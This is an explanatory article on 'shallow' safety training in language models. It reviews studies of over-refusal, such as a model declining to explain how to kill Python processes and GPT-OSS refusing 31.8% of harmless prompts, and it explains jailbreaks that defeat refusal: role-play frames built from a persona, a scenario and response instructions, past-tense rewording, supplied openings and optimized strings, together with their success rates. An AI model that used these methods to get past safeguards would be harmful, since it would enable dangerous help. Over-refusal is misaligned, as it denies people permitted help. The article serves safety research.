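# Shallow safety training: why language models refuse direct requests but comply in role-play

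## How models are taught to refuse, and what "shallow" means

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The training works well on direct requests, but less well when the same request comes inside a story or when the user first gives the model a character to play. Researchers often explain the difference by calling the training "shallow", but the word covers several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how models are trained to refuse.

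### From predicted text to a chat model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Each token of a reply therefore depends on both the request and the tokens before it in the reply, which is why a reply tends to continue the way it began.

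Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to the actual next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may well continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

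A base model given a plain request for help with a burglary might continue with more questions of the same sort, an answer in the style of a web forum, or a scolding, since the web contains all of these. Harmful answers are common. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 330 harmful instructions, and 68.6% of the outputs were harmful. For the chat version, the figure was zero. The chat model's safe behavior was therefore added after pretraining.

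The first addition is a format in which special markers divide the text into messages. Each message has a role: user for the person, assistant for the model, and system for instructions that the operator puts at the top and the person usually doesn't see. These instructions, called the system prompt, may give the date, set a tone or assign the model a part to play. The last thing the model reads before it starts to write is the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

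### Teaching the refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and go on training with the same next-token objective, now counting only the tokens of the reply. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$ the quantity to minimize is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before token $t$. In the burglary case the good reply is a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how such examples are built, lays down rules for rewriting them that show what one can look like. The reply opens with a short statement of refusal, even if the original had it further down, and at least two sentences of explanation follow.

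Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) judges whole replies. Labellers see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. From these choices developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single score $r(x,y)$. It treats the score difference between the chosen reply $y_c$ and the rejected reply $y_r$ as the log-odds that a labeller would choose $y_c$:

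$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function. If labellers keep choosing the refusal over the burglary guide, refusals of that kind earn higher scores. The chat model then writes replies of its own to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chat model so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

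The second term penalizes the model in training for moving away from a frozen reference copy. KL divergence measures how far the two models' probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Lambert writes that the reference is most often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, though it is sometimes loosely described as the base model. Without a restraint like this, the optimizer tends to find text that scores well but that nobody wants. The penalty on a reply is a sum over its tokens. If changing the probabilities of the first few tokens is enough to turn a guide into a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows naturally, the model can get most of the reward with a small part of the possible penalty.

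Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs of replies and skips the reward model. Write $s(y)$ for the log-probability of a reply $y$ under the model in training, minus its log-probability under the frozen reference copy. DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big),$$

which falls when the refusal gains probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the guide does. Only the gap counts. Lambert notes that in practice both replies can lose probability, the rejected one faster, and that some researchers think the lost probability goes to behaviour that neither reply contained. A pair of this kind teaches the model that a refusal beats one particular guide, and it is less clear what it teaches about everything else the model could have written.

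OpenAI's InstructGPT set the classic training recipe in 2022, using about 10,000 supervised examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Training now has many more stages. Developers add large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and some train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end. The makers of the leading models do not publish the details. "Safety fine-tuning" loosely means any part of this training, supervised or not, that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A refusal from a deployed chatbot may instead come from a separate filter, since many products use filters to intercept requests and replies.

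### Personas, frames and how to count a refusal

The same training gives the model a persona, a character with traits and a voice that the model can write as. By default, a chat model plays the helpful, harmless Assistant persona. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, ranks the ways of changing the persona by effect and effort, from prompting, the easiest, to directly manipulating the network's internal state, to further training. In one example from the lecture, researchers fine-tuned a Llama model into several personas, including a sarcastic, a caring and a poetic one, and asked each where to buy steroids. They all declined, though the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger. A new voice does not by itself undo a refusal, although this example covers only one request and its personas came from training rather than from a prompt.

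A framing is text around a request that changes its context but not what is requested. It may supply a persona, a scenario or a stated purpose. The burglary request on its own is a direct request, and putting it inside a piece of fiction makes it a framed one.

The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of replies to harmful requests that give harmful help. Even on harmful requests, the two rates need not add up to 100%, because a reply can fail to refuse and still be useless to a burglar, for example by missing the point or describing the history of locks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, therefore kept a third label for unclear cases, though they did not check whether on-topic answers were accurate. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports refusal and harm as separate labels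 for the same reason. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, instead equates refusal accuracy with one minus the attacker's success rate. If a study shows only that refusals fell, we can't tell how much harmful help replaced them.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request. Lambert's textbook gives the example of Claude 2.1, which in 2023 would not tell a user how to kill the Python processes on a server. XSTest, a common test, contains 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 that are unsafe. Any claim that a model is safe needs to include its over-refusal rate, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model complied with fewer than 1% of harmful prompts in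 every plain, translated or localized set, but it also refused 31.8% of the harmless prompts built to match one of those sets.

Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another model judge them. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4. The Olmo developers used the classifier from *WildGuard* (2024), trained on 86,759 items covering direct and disguised requests. The labels on the test prompts can also be wrong. When Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts check their machine-made prompts in 11 languages, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. So some refusals counted as over-refusals are responses to prompts that people also find dubious. Small differences between studies that use different judges and prompt sets probably mean very little.

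### What "shallow" can mean

Safety training is sometimes called shallow because refusal covers too few kinds of input. Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety fine-tuning, so a model may understand a kind of request that it was never taught to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization. If refusal also doesn't carry over to that kind of request without further training, the model has a coverage gap. A researcher can demonstrate the gap by taking requests the model refuses, putting the same content into another kind of input, and checking that the model still understands the requests but no longer refuses them. The evidence is stronger if adding examples of the new kind to the safety training closes the gap.

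Translating a harmful request can change whether a model refuses it, even without role-play. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of 200 harmful requests in English, but with 13.7% on average after Neuwinger and colleagues translated them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied less often after translation, with 5.3% of requests compared with 13.0% in English. Each model therefore has to be tested separately, because a model trained mostly on English safety data won't necessarily comply more often in other languages.

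Qi and colleagues use "shallow" in a different sense, for alignment that changes the base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal (opening-token concentration). They point out that neither of the main training methods prevents this. People who write supervised examples don't naturally write replies that start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is rewarded on replies it has written itself, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the same shortcut, in which training changes the opening to a refusal and leaves the rest to the model's tendency to continue as it began.

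To test whether safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, researchers can give the base model and the chat model the same harmful answer and compare their next-token probabilities at every position. A large difference at the start that soon shrinks is evidence that it does, and Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama and Gemma models. If a chat model still leaned strongly towards refusal fifty tokens into a burglary guide, that would be evidence against it.

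As a model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token. The remaining complaint is that refusal depends on one signal in these activations, often a single direction, and that something can switch the signal off while the activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. To establish this, rather than just a correlation, a researcher has to remove the signal and see refusals stop, or restore it and see them return, and show separately that the activations still make the distinction. How far refusal depends on such a signal may vary with the training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method, and not only the data, changes how the network computes a refusal. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components, preserved general ability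 and allowed easy correction all at once.

None of these claims implies another. A model trained only in English, on examples that include refusals halfway through a harmful answer, would be able to refuse partway through a reply but might still fail to refuse in Swahili. Another model might open with a refusal in every language and every frame, yet carry a harmful answer through to the end if someone else supplied the opening. Either model could rely on a single internal signal to refuse. So could a model with neither fault, if the signal responded to every kind of harmful request and acted on every token, but removing the signal would stop that model from refusing too. Spreading refusal over hundreds of components doesn't help with an input to which none of them responds.

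A much broader claim, which the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, is that some training after pretraining changes refusals and response style more readily than it changes knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds that evidence from selected models is compatible with this, but warns that locating some refusal behaviour in a few components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Lambert rejects a related idea, that such training mostly teaches format, arguing that reinforcement learning can now teach a base model long chains of reasoning that raise its scores across many tests. A model's refusals can therefore be shallow in any of the senses above even if its later training as a whole changed it deeply.

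### Why role-play is a puzzle

Failure to recognize a harmful request might explain why a model complies when the request is translated or encoded, but it seems a weak explanation for role-play, where the request appears openly, often word for word, in the language of the safety training. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, gave four open models harmful requests directly and then inside four role-play frames. Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% on the direct requests, depending on the model and the test set, while average refusal rates inside the frames ranged from 0 to 10.4%. For three of the models, the framed version also lacked the usual system prompt, which may account for part of the drop. Where the refusal disappeared, the activations over the words of the request still separated harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic, but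 this separation had faded by the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

So these models, at least, still recognize that a request is harmful when role-play gets them to answer it. A gap in training coverage could explain this, if training tied refusal to harmful requests made of the Assistant but never to requests made of a character. It could also happen if training mainly affected the first few tokens of a reply, since a reply that starts in character may already be past the point where the refusal would have come. Or the role-play frame may weaken the internal signal directly. In all three cases, the outward behavior is the same, with the model answering a request it would otherwise refuse.

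## Experiments that keep the request and change the framing

The most direct way to study role-play is to keep a harmful request fixed, change the text around it, and count how often the model still refuses. If nothing else differs between the two versions, the framing caused any change in the refusal rate, but in practice something else often differs. The size of the effect also depends on who judges the replies and how many tries each request gets.

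### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

Chowdhury and colleagues took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and wrote a harmless version of each by hand. Each harmless version keeps the topic, grammatical form and kind of output requested, but drops the harmful aim. For example, a request for a burglary guide might become a request for an equally detailed guide to securing a house. They then placed the requests in four role-play frames, based on academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. They tested four fairly small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B.

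The fall in refusal rates described earlier, from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, is an average over four frames, some more effective than others. The academic frame kept the refusal rate at 1.5% or below in every model on both collections, while the historical frame left it between 12.7% and 21.0% in three of the models. Qwen3-14B refused no requests in any frame.

Gemma refused 18.1% of the harmless AdvBench twins when asked directly, but fewer than 1% of them inside the frames. The frames therefore seem to have lowered Gemma's refusal rate across the board, including for harmless requests, rather than disguising the harm in particular requests. Llama and Qwen2.5 refused under 2% of the twins when asked directly, which is too few to reveal a similar drop.

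The framed requests to Llama and both Qwen models lacked a system message, but this probably explains little of the drop in refusals. Gemma's chat format accepts no system message, so the direct and framed requests it received differed only in the frame, and its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with their default system prompt and with an empty one. Refusal rates on three safety tests changed by less than four points. Chowdhury and colleagues also ran a second experiment that handled system messages the same way throughout, and average refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%.

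### Taking the frame apart

That second experiment cut each frame into three parts. The persona part, before the request, gives the model a role and an assignment. The scenario part surrounds the request and makes it an element of the fictional situation. The response instructions, after the request, set the task, the rules and the form of the output. Including or omitting each part gives eight versions of every prompt, from the bare request to the full frame. The researchers ran all eight on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests, and a judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, as harmful compliance or as neither. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both collections and all four frames:

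| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

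No part of the frame raises harmful compliance much on its own. If the parts' separate effects added up, the full frame would bring harmful compliance to about 35%, but the actual figure is 80.2%. With Qwen3 included in the averages, adding the scenario to the instructions raises harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raises it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raises it by only 12.4 points.

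This comparison somewhat understates the persona's relative effect, because it adds the persona to two other parts but adds each of the others to only one. In the three-model averages, when one other part is already present, the persona adds 24.5 or 31.2 points, depending on which part that is, while the scenario adds 32.9 or 39.4 and the instructions add 33.3 or 46.5. When both other parts are present, the persona adds 14.4 points and either of the others adds just under 30. The persona is therefore the weakest part, but when at least one other part is present, the scenario and instructions add at most roughly twice as much.

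Giving these models only a role, though, lowered their refusal rate just slightly, from 78.0% to 73.3%. This fits the earlier example of the Llama personas, which all declined to help with steroids in their different voices. The prompts people call role-play jailbreaks mostly combine a role or a scenario with instructions about what to produce.

Those instructions are also the part that is least purely a change of framing, because they ask for a certain kind of document and so change what the model is supposed to write as well as the context. Some of their effect may therefore come from fuller answers rather than fewer refusals, as two rows of the table suggest. Persona with scenario and scenario with instructions produce nearly identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%, but the second pair yields 15 points more harmful compliance. With the first pair, a quarter of the replies neither refuse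 nor give harmful help.

When Llama received the harmless twins with the scenario and instructions of the security-exercise frame, the judge labelled 31.4% of its replies as harmful, compared with about 72% for the harmful requests in the same frame. Only 14.3% of the replies to the twins were useful, and more than half were repetitive, incoherent or off-topic. Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell whether the model had drifted into harmful content, written ambiguous material about defence, or confused the judge. If the model did drift, some of the harmful text in framed replies comes from the frame and would have appeared whatever the user asked.

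Each part here is also a single passage written by one team, and another writer's persona might have a larger or smaller effect. The warning against testing a frame's parts one at a time should still apply to other frames, because every part in this experiment would have looked nearly harmless on its own.

### A change of tense

A reworded request can get past a refusal without any character or story. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request on eight models and counted a request as successful if any reply gave harmful help. On GPT-4o, direct requests succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 57% for past-tense versions on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts.

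Other models of the time were also vulnerable. The best-of-20 rate was 27% for Llama-3-8B, 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, none of which gave harmful help when asked directly. It was 98% for R2D2, which was trained specifically to resist adversarial prompts, though R2D2 already answered 23% of the direct requests.

Strictly speaking, changing the tense alters the request itself rather than the text around it. Many questions about how people once did something are harmless, and a model can reasonably answer them as history. But the judges compared each reply with the original harmful request, so a vague historical sketch should not have counted as a successful attack.

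A control experiment used the future tense instead. This worked less well on nearly every model, with a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rewriting the request as a question thus accounts for some of the effect, at least on GPT-4o, and the past tense adds to it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat talk of the past as more innocent, but they tested neither explanation. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the historical frame was the least effective of the four, so a historical setting is evidently not enough on its own to reliably make a model comply.

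Past-tense requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm almost always succeeded, while those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content succeeded less often. The researchers think requests in the second group contain more words that trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, refusal in these models depended partly on surface wording, as one would expect from a coverage gap.

### Closing one gap at a time

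If the problem is a gap in the safety training data, adding examples of the missing kind should fix it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with short refusals and mixed these with ordinary conversations in several proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each mixture and tested it on the other 50 requests, again with 20 attempts each. They also measured over-refusal using 100 harmless requests on similarly sensitive topics.

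| Refusals in the fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% in the fourth row is one success out of 50 test requests, not a sign that the defence had weakened.

A few hundred examples with a stock reply closed the gap. The model had seen refusals for 50 requests and now refused 50 different ones, so refusal carried over to new topics within the past tense, even though it had not carried over from the present tense to the past. This is good evidence for a coverage gap. It also suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could already recognize the harm in past-tense questions, because so few examples with a stock reply would hardly have taught it to do so from nothing.

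Cutting compliance from 24% to zero meant refusing more than a fifth of the harmless requests, and with 30% refusal data the model refused most of them. The mixture with the least refusal data seems to offer the best trade-off, with 24% compliance and 6% over-refusal, compared with 27% and 19% for an ordinary Llama-3-8B. The researchers expect more data to improve the trade-off.

Adding harmless past-tense questions that closely resemble the harmful ones might also help. The training mixtures paired harmful questions about the past with general conversation, so they probably contained little to teach the model the difference between a harmful question about the past and a harmless one. The over-refusal test also used borderline requests rather than plain questions about history, where over-refusal might be worst.

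A developer who patches gaps this way has to know about each gap first. An older attack appends a machine-optimized string of characters to the request. By the stricter of two model judges, strings optimized on another model succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o. Rewriting requests in the past tense also succeeded on 47% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on 65% with GPT-4o. OpenAI had apparently defended GPT-4o against the older attack, but the model was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to the past-tense attack, which was not yet known.

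Patches may still generalize. We cannot tell from the fine-tuning table whether the patched models also became harder to fool with the future tense or with role-play. We also cannot tell from one patch whether over-refusal would keep increasing with each new one, or whether later patches would add almost none because the model had already become more cautious.

### Roles that raise refusal and roles that lower it

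A persona can also make a model refuse more. Hu and colleagues wrote 12 personas, eight subject experts and four general characters, including a "safety monitor". With a long description of the safety monitor, refusals on JailbreakBench, another public test, rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A minimal description produced half that gain. In one test prompt, the user asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B played along when it had no persona, but refused when the operator had assigned it the safety monitor role.

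The persona's effect depends on the model. The persona matched to the safety tests raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety score on JailbreakBench from 19.0% to 29.1% but left Mistral-7B's unchanged at 68.4%. Two models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning refused almost no attacks under any persona. Hu and colleagues believe that this fine-tuning, which included no safety data, had destroyed the original models' tendency to refuse, so the persona had nothing to strengthen. The safety scores count only refused attacks, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better judgment and how much from general caution.

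Averaged over all 12 personas, refusal rates in the three ordinary chat models stayed within about three points of the rates without a persona. This agrees with the eight-way experiment, where the persona alone had a small effect, and it means that having a role doesn't necessarily make a model less safe.

Other experiments do find that a role lowers refusal. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran classic psychology experiments on language models. In one, the subject divides points between two groups formed by a trivial distinction, and people tend to favour their own group. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B declined to take part so often that refusal became the main finding. Adding a one-sentence personality sharply reduced refusals, whether it described someone warm and cooperative or someone skeptical and comfortable with disagreement, so the presence of a character may matter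 more than its traits. But dividing points is not a harmful request, and a model may decline an awkward experiment for different reasons than it declines a burglary guide. Bose also treats the sentence as an instruction to the model, not as proof that it took on a personality.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The characters included the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. The system prompt told the model to stay in character and not to admit to being an AI. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look unsafe, the models refused fewer of the unsafe requests in character than they did without a persona, and more of the safe ones. Playing a character therefore made the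 models worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, not just more permissive.

In the first of these results, harm could have risen much less than refusals fell, because the judge counted a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declined. A joke or an evasion in character counted as an answer. For example, when a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott was asked about shooting a politician, it misread the question and talked about exposing the politician's failings. It did not refuse, but it gave no harmful help.

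The same study also tested long conversations. Generating a separate 100-round conversation for each test question was impractical, so the researchers generated a smaller set of long conversations, cut each one off at ten different points, and asked the test questions at each point. The user interviewed the character in half of the conversations and asked for ordinary things, such as recipes and travel plans, in the other half.

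As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the unsafe requests, until they refused nearly as often as they did without a persona. They also gradually lost the character, as their style, knowledge and measured personality traits drifted back towards the default. This drift was faster in the conversations about recipes and travel. The models also refused more harmless requests over time, but only in the interviews. Larger models showed smaller gaps between persona and default, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still had one.

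The return of refusal suggests that the persona suppressed it only while the persona was strong. This seems to favour explanations in which refusal belongs to the default Assistant, but the evidence is only a correlation over time. A hundred rounds of harmless conversation have effects other than weakening the persona, and a user who spent those rounds building a fiction around a harmful request might see the opposite trend.

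### Judges, attempts and other models

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate as much as the choice of model. For GPT-4o's past-tense replies, GPT-4 as judge gave the 88%, a rule-based check gave 73% and Llama-3-70B gave 65%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same judges gave 53%, 61% and 25%, so the most lenient judge was different for each model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, and GPT-4 scored them at 84% and 78%. But when they read the replies, they found that many were generic and less useful to an attacker, which the scores did not reflect.

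Gemma's refusal rate differed even more between experiments. It refused 52.7% of direct AdvBench requests in the first experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues and 98.8% in the eight-way experiment. The second figure covers about half as many requests, but the difference in scoring probably matters more. The first experiment searched Gemma's replies for typical refusal phrases and signs of step-by-step content, while the second used a model that read the reply. The phrase search could fail to count a long refusal full of safe alternatives as a refusal. The low end of the 41.0–99.4% range, which comes from Gemma, may therefore reflect the phrase search more than the model. The scoring problem doesn't cast doubt on the fall to nearly zero inside the frames, which the first experiment, if anything, understates.

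Even a judge that reads the reply marked 16% of its labels as uncertain in the eight-way experiment, and most of these were labels of harmful compliance. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the worst case, in which every uncertain or "neither" label is wrong in whichever direction hurts the result most. The scenario still adds at least 9.9 points when the instructions are present, and the instructions still add at least 17.9 points when the scenario is present. The effect of adding the persona, measured at 12.4 points, could be anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3. Errors this one-sided are unlikely in practice, but the persona effect is the only one of the three whose sign depends on these labels.

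Repeated attempts also inflate success rates. If a model gives harmful help in 5% of its replies and each try is independent, at least one of 20 tries will succeed on 64% of requests. The best-of-20 rate is a fair measure of risk, because an attacker can try 20 times, but the first-attempt rate better measures how much a change of wording affects the model. If each try on GPT-4o had an independent 57% chance of success, practically every request would have succeeded within 20 attempts, but all 20 failed on 12% of requests. Some requests must therefore be much harder to get through than others, which an average rate doesn't show.

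These rates are hard to extrapolate to other models. When AdvBench requests were framed as a security exercise, the refusal rate fell to 8.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 95.0% to 64.8% in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. That comparison covers one frame on one test, with different scoring, but the difference is large. Reasoning before the answer helped much less. Qwen3-14B still gave harmful help on 91.1% of framed AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode on, compared with 97.4% with it off. In the other three models, machine-written role-play prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of a small sample of requests, with three tries per request. None of these results gives a rate for today's leading models, which need separate tests.

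Such testing, however extensive, also cannot settle what happens inside the model. In the eight-way experiment, the parts of the frame clearly reinforce each other's effect on compliance, but they may not interact inside the model. Suppose that each part lowers some internal tendency to refuse by a fixed amount, and that the model complies once the tendency falls below a threshold, which is different for each request. One part would rarely be enough, two often would be, and adding a third would make less difference because fewer requests would still be refused. This simple addition can reproduce all eight harmful compliance rates in the table, including the small gain from adding the persona last. Such a tendency would fit any of the three explanations of role-play given earlier, so to choose between them, researchers have to measure more than whether the model refused.

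## Measurements of the reply, token by token

Next-token probabilities can show where in a reply safety fine-tuning changed the model, which a refusal rate cannot show because it reduces each reply to a single label. Qi and colleagues introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in a 2024 study of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which they published at ICLR in 2025.

### Stock openings

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". Gemma's chat model began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". To find out how much of the models' safety these few words could explain, Qi and colleagues started a base model's reply with a refusal opening and let the model write the rest. The table gives the share of replies that were harmful.

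| Opening supplied | Llama-2 base | Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time, the higher figure being Gemma's. The Gemma base model with the longest opening gave them slightly less often than that. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as harmful, so these figures may leave out some milder harmful help from the base models.

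A base model has learned from pretraining that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions. The experiment shows that a model could learn a shortcut during safety fine-tuning by making only this opening more likely, but it doesn't show that the chat models learned that shortcut.

### Where the chat model differs from its base

To test that, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers that neither model had written. They took the same 330 instructions, generated an answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, and compared the chat and base models along each answer. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the KL divergence at position $k$ is

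$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Averaging $D_k$ over all the answers gives a curve along the length of the reply.

In an invented example, a model can only refuse or continue. At the first position, the chat model gives refusal a probability of 97% and the base model gives it 2%, so the divergence is about 3.7. Thirty tokens into a burglary guide, the chat model gives refusal 5% and the base model still gives it 2%, so the divergence is under 0.02. The chat model is still more likely to refuse than the base model, but it will almost certainly continue the guide.

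The measured curves for Llama and Gemma had this general shape, as expected if training took the shortcut. A reply that begins without a refusal tends to continue without one.

Ordinary safety tests can miss this. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can push the product to zero by pushing the first factor to zero, even if the second factor stays at one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a proof that gradient descent from a base model tends to produce this result.

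The curve is weaker evidence for a safety shortcut than it may look. Qi and colleagues write that the models use most of their KL "budget" on the opening, but the penalty in RLHF applies to replies the model writes itself, which for these requests are nearly all refusals, while the curve was measured on harmful answers written by a different model. It shows where training left the base model's predictions unchanged, and the penalty may or may not be the reason.

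Qi and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the difference between chat and base models also shrinks over the course of replies unrelated to safety. Some of the early peak may therefore come from learning to talk like an assistant rather than from safety training. Comparing the chat model with one that had the same conversational training but no safety training would separate the two effects.

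Even when divergence is low late in a reply, the model can still have information that the content is harmful without using it to stop. In experiments for *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the marker that opens the assistant's turn and inserted it again partway through a reply. The activations at the marker clearly separated harmful from harmless content, much more clearly than those at the tokens the model had generated. Inserting the marker also made the model more likely to refuse.

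### Teaching a model to recover

If safety training neglects the later tokens because its examples never include a reply that starts badly, adding such examples should help. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. In the other half, it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model learns to stop without also learning to write the harmful part. To protect its other abilities, the researchers mixed in four harmless examples for every safety example, with answers from the original model.

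The divergence from the base model rose over the later tokens. That alone proves little, because KL divergence measures the size of a change and not whether the change makes the model safer. The researchers therefore also tested replies that already contained part of a harmful answer and measured how often the model continued harmfully. They repeated the training with different limits on $k$:

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | No recovery training | Up to 5 in training | Up to 25 | Up to 100 |
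|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 30.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| 160 | 47.9% | 40.0% | 22.7% | 6.7% |

Recovery carries over only partly to depths beyond those in training. A model trained to recover from at most 5 harmful tokens does well after 5, but after 40 it continues harmfully 41.8% of the time. With training on up to 100 tokens, most of the benefit extends to 160. Position in the reply is therefore somewhat like tense in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, where refusal carried over to new topics but not to a new form of request. The concentration of safety training's effects in the opening tokens can also be seen as a gap in coverage, in this case of positions in the reply rather than kinds of request.

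The benefits also extended to attacks that were not in the training data. The success rate of attacks using machine-optimized strings fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on the researchers' own test set. Another attack samples many replies under different settings and keeps the most harmful one. Its success rate fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one test set and from 54.9% to 11.3% on another.

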